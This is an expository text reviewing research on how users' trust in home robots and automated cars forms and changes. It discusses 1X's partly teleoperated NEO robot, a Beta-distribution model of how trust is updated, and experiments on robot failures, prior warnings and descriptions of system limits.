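Knowing the demonstration mode removes most of this confusion, but "remote" can mean that an operator only approves a grip or that they move every finger. Even when an operator steers the robot throughout, a successful demonstration shows that its hands can hold a wine glass. It doesn't show whether the software can find the glass and choose the right grip.

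### What 1X has told buyers about NEO

1X's NEO poses this problem because both the company's software and its staff can run the robot. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch statement of 28 October 2025, lists opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night as things NEO does from day one. It also describes NEO folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying up, and presents a remote 1X Expert as a fallback. On its order page, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy" and gives laundry as its example of a job for the Expert. Someone who read only the launch statement could reasonably expect NEO to fold laundry by itself.

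1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged to journalists that human operators would do most of the work remotely at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that NEO probably can't handle a task alone if it takes more than 30 seconds. Before the first deliveries, OODA Loop noted that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. Without such a list, owners can't form separate expectations for each chore.

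Descriptions of the operator's role vary too. According to the order page, the Expert will "remotely supervise" the robot's actions, while the launch statement uses the word "guide". Fortune (2025) reported that customers would book cleaning sessions in an app and a remote operator would carry out the chores, and Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* describes operators taking control through virtual-reality headsets. The software deserves most of the credit for a folded shirt if the Expert only supervises, but not if the Expert moves the robot's arms.

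Buyers do get information about access to their homes. The Jerusalem Post reports that an app lets owners decide when an operator may take control and what the operator will do. Ynet reported that 1X would make buyers in the initial rollout agree that employees could see inside their homes through the robot's cameras and control it remotely. BGR points out that the employee can also hear what the robot hears during a session.

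Buyers reserved 10,000 robots within five days of the launch, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), an update from 30 April. Full-scale production had begun by the time of the update, but the first robots were going to 1X's own staff for testing in homes. The company repeated its promise to start customer deliveries in 2026, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming". Public knowledge of what it can do has therefore come mainly from 1X and from short trials by journalists. In one trial, a Wall Street Journal reporter had NEO fetch water from the fridge and try the dishwasher, and Fortune called the results mixed.

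The April update also contains the claim that NEO was "already better than marketed", but it does not name any household chore that NEO had newly learned to do alone. A buyer who read it would have reason to expect more of the robot in general, but could not tell which chores had improved.

### Who is steering in the video

On its product page, 1X puts the word "Autonomous" on clips of NEO walking to a person and putting away dishes. The label helps viewers know whose skill they are watching. But OODA Loop notes that the company's website also shows NEO vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading the dishwasher, and that humans may still handle some of these jobs.

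Other makers do not make clear who is in control. Unitree, a Chinese robot company, released a promotional video of its H2-X humanoid fighting off an intruder, lifting a car off a trapped person and pulling a pedestrian out of traffic. The video never shows whether an operator was controlling the robot, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which was summarising the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. Unitree included a caption explaining that the advertised eight hours of battery endurance is standing time, and it could have captioned the operating mode in the same way.

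Viewers who don't know who is in control have to guess. After NEO's launch, InsideEVs quoted a TikTok user, Ray, who concluded that "everything that this robot does is 100% teleoperated" and that the robots delivered in 2026 would not be autonomous at all. 1X had said that NEO would open doors and fetch things by itself from the first day. If 1X is right, Ray expected too little. Yamamoto and colleagues' participants made the opposite error, praising the autonomous robot's intelligence without knowing that it had a hidden helper.

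Even an accurate "Autonomous" label leaves out how often the robot fails. The fetching robot succeeds with glassware 60% of the time, so it would carry three glasses in a row without a breakage in about 22% of takes (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A film crew would need about five takes on average to get a clip with no breakages, and could then truthfully label it "Autonomous". Viewers would need to know the number of attempts as well as the mode.

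A video can also show real autonomy in a different skill from the one users need. Koetsier describes a video by 1X's chief designer, Dar Sleeper, in which someone asks a NEO head with no body to choose a film, and it starts *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. Koetsier adds that laundry and fetching drinks are very hard for current robots, and the head's success with a television menu is no evidence that NEO can do either.

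### The case for letting an operator in

Remote operation lets a robot do useful work before its software is ready. Paying an operator to bring the wine glasses was the cheapest option for the fetching robot's owner. Yamamoto and colleagues argue that homes are too complicated for robots to do every task by themselves, and that recordings of remote work can help train them. In one of their examples, a helper uses the robot to support a person with a limb disability at home. 1X also presents its Expert sessions as a way both to finish the chore and to train NEO.

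Some people want a human in control for reasons unrelated to skill. One of Yang and colleagues' participants said a remote operator who feeds the dog would be like a pet sitter. Another thought an elderly mother would feel less lonely if a person controlled the robot during a board game.

The main objection is privacy. Ray pictured an unknown operator "looking into my house and seeing everything in my house". TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* points out that, because the robot has arms and hands, people may also fear that someone could ransack their home remotely. Consent partly addresses these fears. Yang and colleagues' participants were judging an operator who could log in at any time, whereas a NEO owner can approve each session, block access and choose the tasks. According to The Robot Report, owners can also mark rooms as off limits and have the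 software blur people's faces. Trust in the operator raised the predicted sense of agency by 1.25 points, so these controls could matter a lot if they make the operator easier to trust. No study here has tested the controls.

The buyer has consented, but guests and children in the same kitchen may not have. Børnich conceded that there is always a risk of a security breach, and an intruder could gain access without the owner's approval. Agreeing to a session is also separate from agreeing to later use of the recordings. TechRadar quotes 1X's assurance that owners who don't want to help improve NEO can opt out, but an operator would still have to see the room to work in it.

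Visible signals address the fear of an unseen operator. According to Gadget Review, 1X says that light rings on NEO's ears come on when remote control is active. 1X's order page says the rings also show, among other things, the battery level and whether NEO is paying attention, so owners will have to learn what each display means. The lights also help only people who are in the room. Owners who schedule chores for when they are out, as 1X invites them to do, would need a record in the app of when an operator was present and what the operator did. The record would also help owners tell whether NEO or the operator cleaned the kitchen, even if they stopped noticing the lights after a few weeks.

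Speech can be more specific than a light. In the mixed mode of Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment, the robot drove to the table, told the participant that it couldn't pick up the pen, and asked the helper to do it. Participants therefore learned which part of the job the robot needed help with. They ranked this mode about as high for security as full remote control and rated the robot friendlier, at 3.83 out of 5 compared with 3.17.

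## How trust changes as the assistant succeeds and fails

Once the fetching robot has carried a few cups, its owner can judge it by its performance as well as by its looks, voice and maker's videos. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) calls the trust people form in a robot before using it "initial learned trust", and the trust they adjust during use "dynamic learned trust". Every fetch can change dynamic learned trust, but the change does not always bring it closer to the robot's actual ability.

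### Comparing expectation with performance

Trust changes in a loop. The owner expects a result, watches what the robot does, compares the two, and raises or lowers their trust. According to Miller and colleagues, the more new information differs from what a person expected, the more it changes their trust. An owner who was sure the robot could carry a cup learns little from seeing it succeed and a lot from seeing it drop one. The new trust level then affects whether the owner sends the robot again, and therefore what evidence they see next.

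*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes a newly bought home robot that reminds an older person of a monthly check-up. The doctor has moved the appointment, but the robot has not updated its calendar, and the person discovers this only on arriving. Their trust in the robot will probably fall. After many more reminders, some correct and some wrong, they will have a better idea of when to check the calendar themselves.

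### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang turned this loop into a mathematical model. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Roughly, *a* is the user's evidence in the robot's favour and *b* the evidence against it, including any impressions from before the first use. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

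trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a weight *s* to *a*, and each failure adds a weight *f* to *b*. For most people *f* is larger than *s*, which matches earlier studies in which failures usually changed trust more than successes did.

Suppose the owner of the fetching robot starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so trust is 8/10, or 0.80. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*. If the robot drops a cup, *b* rises to 5 and trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. Twelve successes in a row then raise *a* to 20 and bring trust back to 20/25, or 0.80.

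Rearranging the formula gives the size of each step:

- rise after a success = *s*/(*a* + *b* + *s*) × (1 − trust)
- fall after a failure = *f*/(*a* + *b* + *f*) × trust

The last term in each line is the gap between what the owner expected and what happened. At a trust of 0.80, this gap is much larger for a failure than for a success, so a failure would change trust more even if the two weights were equal. The fraction in front shrinks as evidence accumulates, so early events have a large effect. An owner with *a* = 80 and *b* = 20 also has a trust of 0.80, but it is based on ten times as much evidence, so one dropped cup lowers it only to 0.78.

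Both owners need the same twelve successes to recover, because the number required is (*f*/*s*) × (*a*/*b*), which depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, not their size. By this arithmetic, the more an owner trusted the robot before a single accident, the more successes it takes to restore that trust. An owner whose trust was 0.50 would need only three, and one whose trust was 0.95 would need 57.

In the model, trust after long use approaches *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the robot's true success rate. This limit equals *r* when the weights are equal and is lower with the illustrative weights.

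| Robot's true success rate | Trust settles at, with equal weights | Trust settles at, if a failure counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% |

So experience alone does not guarantee calibration. In the earlier calculation, handing over the cups was worthwhile if the robot's chance of success was above 80%. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time qualifies, but an owner whose trust puts that chance at 75% would carry the cups by hand. The 80% threshold already accounts for the loss from a breakage, so an owner who also gives breakages extra weight when estimating the robot's chance of success counts that loss twice.

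Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who ran a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. They steered the drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, with help from an automatic detector whose reliability was 70%, 80% or 90%. After each of 100 trials, they reported their trust. The model received each person's first ten reports and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest. Its average error was 0.072 on a trust scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, which Guo and Yang had adapted to use only the drones' record of successes and failures, had average errors of 0.101 and 0.139.

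Some participants did not fit the pattern, including a group Guo and Yang call "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down throughout, and another they call "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported very low trust almost all the time. Krakovski, Aharony and Edan (2022), in *Robotic Exercise Trainer*, also found that people respond to failure differently. Of 51 students who exercised with a small robot, 24 said that it had trouble recognising their movements, and their ratings varied more than those of the other 27. Their trust was also lower, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

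The model assumes that the robot's ability stays constant and that each result is clear at once. In a home, software updates and worn grippers change the robot's ability, and a result may not be obvious immediately, as with the missed check-up. The drone data also cover only about an hour of use. The model does not separate one skill from another, so the owner of the fetching robot would need one pair of numbers for cups, another for glasses, and further pairs for remote operation. People may also judge a robot's skills separately. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a pilot study with nine people, found that trust tended to be higher when the robot's earlier failure had been in an unrelated task, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

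### When the failure comes

Suppose the owner who starts at 0.80 sees one failure and twenty successes. If the failure comes first, trust falls to 0.62 and then climbs to 0.85. If it comes last, trust climbs to 0.93 and then falls to 0.85. A questionnaire at the end would therefore not reveal the order, but the order could greatly affect what the owner does. Someone who sends the robot only while their trust is at least 0.80 would stop after an initial failure and never see the twenty successes.

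*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) varied when a robot's autonomy became unreliable as participants operated it through a set of difficult scenarios. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched autonomy modes, and how well they thought they had performed. Their trust was also more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which is a problem for any model of trust that uses only the robot's record.

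In a second experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust during the run, because a rating taken afterwards can hide changes along the way and give too much weight to the beginning and the end. *Designing Robots for Humans*, by co-author Yanco, reports that an early drop in reliability harmed real-time trust differently from a drop in the middle or near the end. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues, 2021) summarises the finding more strongly, saying that the earlier the drop occurs, the more it damages trust. If early failures also leave people with less trust at the end, Guo and Yang's model would need changing, because it allows the order of successes and failures to affect only how trust changes along the way, not its final level.

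The experiment also tested a display of the robot's confidence in itself. According to Yanco, the display did not change trust, but operators chose better between controlling the robot themselves and letting it work on its own. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. So people can rely on a robot more sensibly while their trust ratings stay the same.

People may give early events even more weight than they should because they make up their minds quickly. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants monitored a simulated robot arm in virtual reality and judged how reliable it was before they had seen enough attempts to know. An owner who decides after three fetches that the robot is clumsy may be right, but has very little evidence.

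### Which failures people count

The model gives every failure the same weight. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, compared several kinds of failure by asking 326 people online to bet on a robot arm that had to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants staked two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The scores changed as follows after participants saw the robot fail.

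| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos flask in the bin | +0.19 |

The statistical evidence that the five failures differ is weak (*p* = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). Still, throwing away a thermos flask did not lower the robot's score, even though it is worse for the owner than pushing a bottle around, which only wastes time. Part of the reason is that 42% of those who saw the thermos video thought the robot had succeeded. Others gave it credit for its grip. One person who saw the robot put the stapler in the bin wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." That is a reasonable judgement of the arm, but owners who trusted the robot for this reason would be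 ignoring its trouble in telling rubbish from belongings.

Trust mostly recovered after two further videos in which the robot did the job properly, with 95% of all participants then betting on it with at least middling confidence. Those who had first seen an unrepaired failure still scored 3.88 on average, compared with 4.58 for the others. Recovery took twelve successes in the illustration. It may have been faster here because the participants had little reason to trust the robot highly to begin with, and the model predicts quicker recovery from a lower start. They were also watching videos and could lose at most two dollars on a bet.

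People may also trust a robot less after events that were not its fault. Bender and colleagues had 15 people carry a table between two areas with an autonomous robot designed to help older people with lifting. The eight who had no failures gave the robot an average trust score of 4.16, and the seven who had failures averaged 3.07. The participants caused these failures themselves, for example by steering too close to an obstacle, which made the robot stop to avoid a collision. Stopping was the correct response, so the participants may have trusted the robot less because a safety feature worked. It is also possible that people who were uneasy with the robot from the start steered it worse. One participant attributed two poor attempts at the beginning to not yet having a feel for how the robot reacts.

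In a study of a factory robot, by contrast, errors had no clear effect on trust. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017), people built a toy racing car with Baxter, a two-armed robot that handed over parts and displayed instructions on its screen while a hidden operator triggered each step. With some participants, Baxter missed a part, gave wrong instructions, or did both, then apologised and corrected itself; with the others, it made no errors. Among the 18 people analysed, those who had worked with a faulty Baxter did not rate it significantly less trustworthy or less competent than the others did.

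Faults may still lower trust. Only eight of the 18 participants had the faulty robot, so the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. The task was also confusing enough to hide the difference, because a user has to recognise a failure before it can lower their trust. Half of the participants needed help from a person, five reported faults in a robot that had made none, and one didn't notice the faults that did occur.

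Afterwards, the researchers asked, "What would make you trust Baxter more?" They classified the answers of four of the 18 participants as "Demonstration and proof". Another four wanted to teach or program the robot themselves, three mentioned a competent programmer, and two wanted a simple task with little risk. The participants had already worked with Baxter, so their answers concern what would have added to that experience. The answers also concern what would raise trust, which is a different question from what would make trust accurate.

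### Doing what a faulty robot asks

Sarkar and colleagues based their experiment partly on one that Salem, Lakatos and colleagues ran in a house and reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015). Participants met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily, for example by taking detours on its way across a room. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking the participant to pour orange juice over a plant. According to Sarkar and colleagues, people found the faulty robot less reliable, competent and trustworthy than the correct one. Even so, more than half of all participants did as the robot asked.

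Here the participants noticed the faults and lowered their trust ratings, but lower trust did not reliably make them more cautious. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, point to a similar result from research on emergencies, in which people tended to follow a robot over their own instincts even after it had performed badly. An owner could therefore judge a robot accurately and still follow a bad instruction from it.

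Obedience in an experiment is hard to interpret, though. Participants may have assumed that the researchers had approved the requests, in which case they were trusting the researchers more than the robot. The plant also wasn't theirs, and people might well refuse to water their own plants with orange juice. Testing that would require a robot in the participant's own home.

### Rising trust without evidence of skill

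Trust can rise even when the user has learned nothing about what the robot can do by itself. For example, a user who can't see the robot's near misses has fewer reasons to worry. In a project report published by Grantome, from a laboratory that worked with Yanco's, operators trusted a robot more when they were less aware of its situation.

Olatunji, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, found steady or rising trust in a much friendlier setting. Twelve people aged 60 to 97 spent about two and a half hours in a model home with Stretch, the one-armed robot that Yang and colleagues used in their survey. They watched videos of it, then saw it deliver things to a researcher, and finally had it bring them a bottle of water and made a video call on its tablet. They filled in a trust questionnaire at the beginning and the end. Nobody's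 rating fell on any item, and the ratings that changed rose by about 20%.

The researchers had driven Stretch with a game controller the whole time. They wanted to find out what older people would like from a robot that worked as intended, so they imitated voice control and prevented any unplanned behaviour. The method suits that purpose, but it meant that participants never saw Stretch misunderstand a request or miss the bottle. One participant admired "being able to just talk to it" and the way it followed everything the researcher said, both of which depended on the operator's skill.

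The study cannot show whether trust became better calibrated, because the researchers did not measure how well Stretch works alone. A rise in a participant's estimate from 60% to 80% would be an improvement if Stretch alone delivers the bottle 95% of the time, but would increase overtrust if the true rate is 50%. Without a comparison group, the study also can't separate the effect of the deliveries from the effect of enjoying an afternoon with attentive researchers.

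A robot's manner can raise trust too. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) tested this in a pilot study with Misty II, a small mobile robot that ran without a hidden operator. Participants worked with it on a detective puzzle about a missing robot. One version of Misty offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and volunteered help. The other answered questions and otherwise mostly checked whether the participant was still there. The main analysis covered 24 of the 29 participants, because speech recognition had largely failed for the other five.

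| Measure (0 to 100) | Responsive robot | Neutral robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as experienced during the task | 67 | 39 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 77 | 59 |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 66 | 60 |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Overall trust was related to how often Misty expressed empathy, but not significantly related to how well participants had done. This fits the idea that people reward a robot for being pleasant. Similarly, the chatty robot's conversation in the microwave meal study slightly raised people's estimates of its physical skill.

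But the responsive Misty was also more useful. Its guidance was helpful in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral version, and it was unhelpful less often. On the one puzzle that nobody could solve without the robot, nine of 14 people succeeded with the responsive version and three of ten with the neutral one. With so few people, chance could explain that difference, and it could also explain why overall accuracy did not clearly differ. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been deserved. The effect on trust is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Heron and Lau included the five failed conversations, the estimated advantage fell to about seven points on both scales, with margins of error that included zero. Because of dropouts, they also had not assigned everyone to a version at random.

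Even if the responsive robot deserved more trust, its users may have trusted it too much or too little. The puzzle scores measure what a person and a robot achieved together, so they can't be used to judge trust in the robot alone. Heron and Lau did not compare participants' trust with how often Misty's own answers were right. All the evidence in this study came from conversation, so an owner deciding whether to hand Misty's successor a wine glass would also need a record of how well it handles objects.

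## Telling users about limits before they start

The fetching robot's maker can tell owners about its limits before they use it, through a manual, a short video or a spoken introduction. This costs less than a demonstration and doesn't need the robot in the room. The message can be vague or precise. "This robot may drop things" can lead owners to expect less of it with every object. "Working alone, this robot drops four glasses in ten, so book an operator for glassware" lowers their expectations only for glassware, not cups, and only when the robot works alone. Researchers have tried both kinds of message with robots, but the most detailed evidence on precise ones comes from partly self-driving cars.

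### Lowering expectations in general

In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) tested whether setting people's expectations before they meet a robot changes how they judge it. Participants heard an introduction that set either high or low expectations, then met Pleo, a toy dinosaur, or AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Those with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. The result could plausibly have gone the other way, since people who expect little might notice every fault.

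Only 24 people took part, about six for each combination of robot and introduction, so one or two unusual participants could have shifted the result. Higher ratings are also not necessarily more accurate. Both groups met the same robots, and people who were led to expect little of a robot dog may overrate it when it does better than they expected.

The test closest to a home assistant used the Toyota robot that fetched pens for Yamamoto and colleagues. In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues asked 35 people to hang a banner with the robot after an introduction that set either low or high expectations of its abilities. The robot worked by itself, but the researchers had programmed it to make mistakes, such as dropping its end of the banner. According to UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette*, an article about Takayama's research, the researchers had told some participants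 that the robot might malfunction.

People with low expectations rated the robot as more reliable and trusted it more after working with it than before. They also regained more trust after its first mistake. People with high expectations rated it as less reliable afterwards, but their trust did not change. If that pattern holds for other robots, high expectations could be risky, because people would notice that a robot is unreliable and still trust it.

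These results show which way ratings moved, but not how close they came to the robot's true reliability. They are therefore stronger evidence that a warning protects trust from a first failure than that it makes trust accurate.

A warning may also make a later explanation more convincing. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) describes two online studies, with 600 people in total, in which short videos set high or low expectations of two social robots, Furhat and Pepper. When Furhat failed, explaining why improved people's view of it, especially if they had expected little. Pepper's explanations made little difference. Takayama told UC Santa Cruz that she wished companies would show more of the failed takes that come before a successful one in their videos.

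### Stating a limit when it matters

A robot can also state its own limits when they matter. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) studied a wheeled robot that guides visitors through a building but cannot press lift buttons. They showed each of 364 people one of four 90-second videos in which the robot asked a visitor to press the buttons. In two of the videos, it mentioned its limitations, with phrases such as "I can't quite reach the buttons". The researchers also varied whether it stated its intentions, for example that it wanted to call the lift.

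| Average rating | Limits not stated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the robot (out of 5) | 3.24 | 3.77 |
| Uncertainty about the help it needed (out of 7) | 3.52 | 1.87 |
| Willingness to use it (out of 7) | 4.26 | 4.57 |

Stating limits had no significant effect on trust in the robot's competence or honesty. Stating intentions helped the robot much less than stating limits did. It raised liking slightly but did not significantly change willingness to use the robot, and stating intentions without limits made people more uncertain. A visitor who knows that the robot is going to the laboratory still doesn't know what it can't do on the way there.

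Participants watched someone else press the buttons, then answered questions about whether the robot would be fun to use and whether they would use it in an unfamiliar building. Despite the paper's title, the experiment therefore did not measure whether people helped. The extra willingness also seems to have come from liking the robot more, and the limitation videos contained other friendly lines, such as "I am here as your tour guide". A charming robot with no stated limits might have increased willingness as much. The drop in uncertainty is easier to attribute to the stated limitation, because those questions were about why, whether, when and how the robot might need help.

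The result on trust may not extend to limits that are harder to see. Viewers could easily accept that a wheeled platform can't reach a button, and the robot did everything else correctly. An owner can't tell from the fetching robot's appearance that it has trouble detecting clear glass, and once told, would have good reason to trust it less with wine glasses.

### Three descriptions of one cruise control

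Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to stay a safe distance behind the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Like the owner of a home robot, the driver shares a physical task with a machine and has to know its limits.

In the doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato tested how the first description of a cruise control system affects what drivers later believe about it. Three matched groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the same system, then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

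| Description | Problems it mentioned | Trust at the start | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that drivers would meet | Between the other two | Rose steadily |
| Idealised | None | Highest | Fell steadily, with no recovery |
| Over-critical | Real ones and some that never occurred | Lowest | Rose steadily |

The cruise control had the same faults in every group, so the faults alone can't explain why trust fell in only one. Drivers who knew about a problem in advance could encounter it without losing trust, but the problems came as an unpleasant surprise to drivers who had read the idealised description.

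Rising trust would be of doubtful value if drivers had stopped paying attention, so Beggiato gave them a visual task to do while driving. The assumption was that a driver who expects trouble will leave the task and watch the road. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations the cruise control might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after they had met the problem once. The correct description therefore made drivers more careful at particular moments, which gave their trust some functional and temporal specificity.

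Experience brought all three groups' mental models closer to that of the correctly informed group. Drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered, which explains part of this change. By the second drive, they were already paying less attention to those situations. This did no harm in the simulator, because the problems that never occurred were fictitious.

In another study, on real roads, Beggiato had 15 newcomers to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive a car with the system ten times along one route over two months. Their trust, acceptance and skill rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. But they still tended to forget real limits that never came up on the route, so Beggiato recommends periodic reminders. An owner who reads that the fetching robot can't detect a hot pan,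 and then doesn't cook near it for weeks, could forget the warning in the same way.

### Why an expected failure does less damage

Guo and Yang's counting model suggests how a warning might protect trust. Suppose an owner has heard nothing about the fetching robot's limits and has a single level of trust for all its skills. The owner starts with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, so trust is 0.90, and a failure again counts three times as much as a success. A guest sends the robot for a wine glass, and the glass breaks. Trust in the robot falls to 9/13, or about 0.69, for every object in the kitchen. That is below the 80% threshold, so the owner stops sending it for cups as well. Seven successes would bring trust back to 0.80, but the owner won't see them because the owner now carries the cups.

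A second owner has read that the robot is good with cups and poor with glassware, and keeps one pair of numbers for cups (9 and 1) and another for glasses (3 and 2). The same accident lowers this owner's trust in the robot with glasses from 0.60 to 3/8, or about 0.38. Trust with cups stays at 0.90, and the robot keeps fetching cups.

The description helps the second owner because, with it, they can tell which of the robot's skills the accident is evidence about. An owner given only a vague warning that the robot "may drop things" might be less shocked by the broken glass but would still have no reason to treat cups differently.

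### Knowing a limit and reacting in time

Complete information can improve people's decisions about when to rely on a machine without making them faster at taking over from it. *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024), a study from Dresden, tested 45 people in a simulated car that could drive itself to different degrees. One group learned all the conditions for switching the automation on and all the limitations they would meet on the half-hour drive, while the other group learned only a third of each.

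After half an hour of driving, the second group, which had received a partial description, had mental models about as accurate as those the first group had formed from the complete description alone. The complete description also supported better reliance on the automation. But the groups did not differ in how quickly or how well they took over when they had to.

That limitation matters less for much of what a home robot does. The owner of the fetching robot usually decides whether it should carry a wine glass before it sets off, and can take a minute to decide. Speed matters once the robot is tilting a pan of hot soup, and an owner who has read about spills may still not find the stop button in time.

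In an earlier driving experiment (Körber, Baseler and Bengler, 2017), the way the car was introduced appeared to make a large difference to how quickly drivers took over. Forty people spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway in a car that drove itself but could signal them to take control. Half had received an introduction meant to promote trust in the car, and half had received one meant to lower it. Partway through, an obstacle appeared that the car could not handle. Drivers given the trust-promoting introduction took 1,154 milliseconds longer to take over, enough for a car at 120 kilometres an hour to travel about 38 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. With 20 people in each group, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

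According to FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article from a simulator company, both groups' introductions consisted of a video, a text and a practice drive of about two minutes. The trust-lowering video had an extra scene in which a driver took over. The trust-lowering text described a take-over as possible at any time, while the other text called it unlikely. On the practice drive, the other group took over on an empty road. The trust-lowered group had to take over at short notice to avoid hitting a broken-down car, which closely resembled the emergency they would face later.

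This rehearsal could explain why take-over times differed so much between these groups but not between the Dresden groups, which differed in how much information they received. FAAC calls the trust-promoted drivers a control group whose existing ideas went unchallenged, but these drivers had read that a take-over was unlikely. The study had no third group with a neutral introduction, so the collisions could be due to too much reassurance as easily as to a missing warning.

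Accounts of the experiment also conflict over two less urgent situations, in which drivers could take over but did not need to. In the researchers' own summary, the trust-promoted drivers had 3.65 times the odds of overruling the car in one situation and 5 times the odds in the other. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019) reports the reverse, with the trust-lowered drivers taking control 2.5 times as often. The second version fits the other results better, because the trust-promoted drivers watched the road less and spent more time on a side task, which would make them unlikely to intervene more. The summary may have swapped the groups or given the odds of leaving the car in charge. Because the direction is in doubt, the figures can't be used to estimate how much an introduction changes reliance, but the glance, take-over and collision results don't depend on them.

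### Do warnings just make people trust less?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that warnings work by making people warier of everything. A household would benefit from the extra caution with glassware but be worse off for it with cups. The general warning in the earlier calculation had this effect and left the household worse off than its original overtrust did.

The driving evidence counts against this objection. Correctly informed drivers became more careful in particular situations while their overall trust rose. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), a study of 26 people, found that drivers' mental models of the cruise control influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. If warnings helped only by lowering trust, trust should have made a difference.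 The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect of trust, but the result suggests that knowing what a machine can't do is more useful than being generally suspicious of it.

A recent chatbot experiment gives the sceptic more support. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard one-line disclaimer with sets of cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some of the 500 participants saw cards about general risks and others saw cards about health. Some also read about how chatbots work and why the risks arise.

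The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Trust fell on every part of the scale, from belief in the chatbot's competence to willingness to follow its advice. People were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot with the cards (an average of 3.85) than without them (3.97). Explaining how chatbots work had no clear effect on trust or on this confidence.

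Trust fell more among people who knew less about AI, who had trusted chatbots more to begin with. Zhou and colleagues also asked how comfortable people would be using a chatbot instead of a search engine for five purposes. The cards clearly reduced the preference for chatbots for medical questions and for help in living with an impairment, but hardly changed it for companionship. This looks like the beginning of functional specificity, where trust varies by task, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. The study also didn't measure how good the chatbot was at each task, so it can't show whether people became wary of the right ones.

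Users' confidence is also an imperfect measure of whether a warning worked. The fetching robot's owner may feel sure about sending it for everything, then become less sure after learning about its limits with glassware. The owner would then be making better decisions despite feeling less confident.

A warning is more useful if it helps people recognise the cases it applies to. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in Britain judged an AI system that assessed photographs of skin lesions for cancer. One group learned that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the result even if the lesion was the same. This group sometimes rated individual cases differently from people who had seen no examples, but the differences were inconsistent across measures of calibration. Showing other groups examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference.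 The warning described a specific weakness, but it didn't show which of the participants' 15 cases the system had got wrong.

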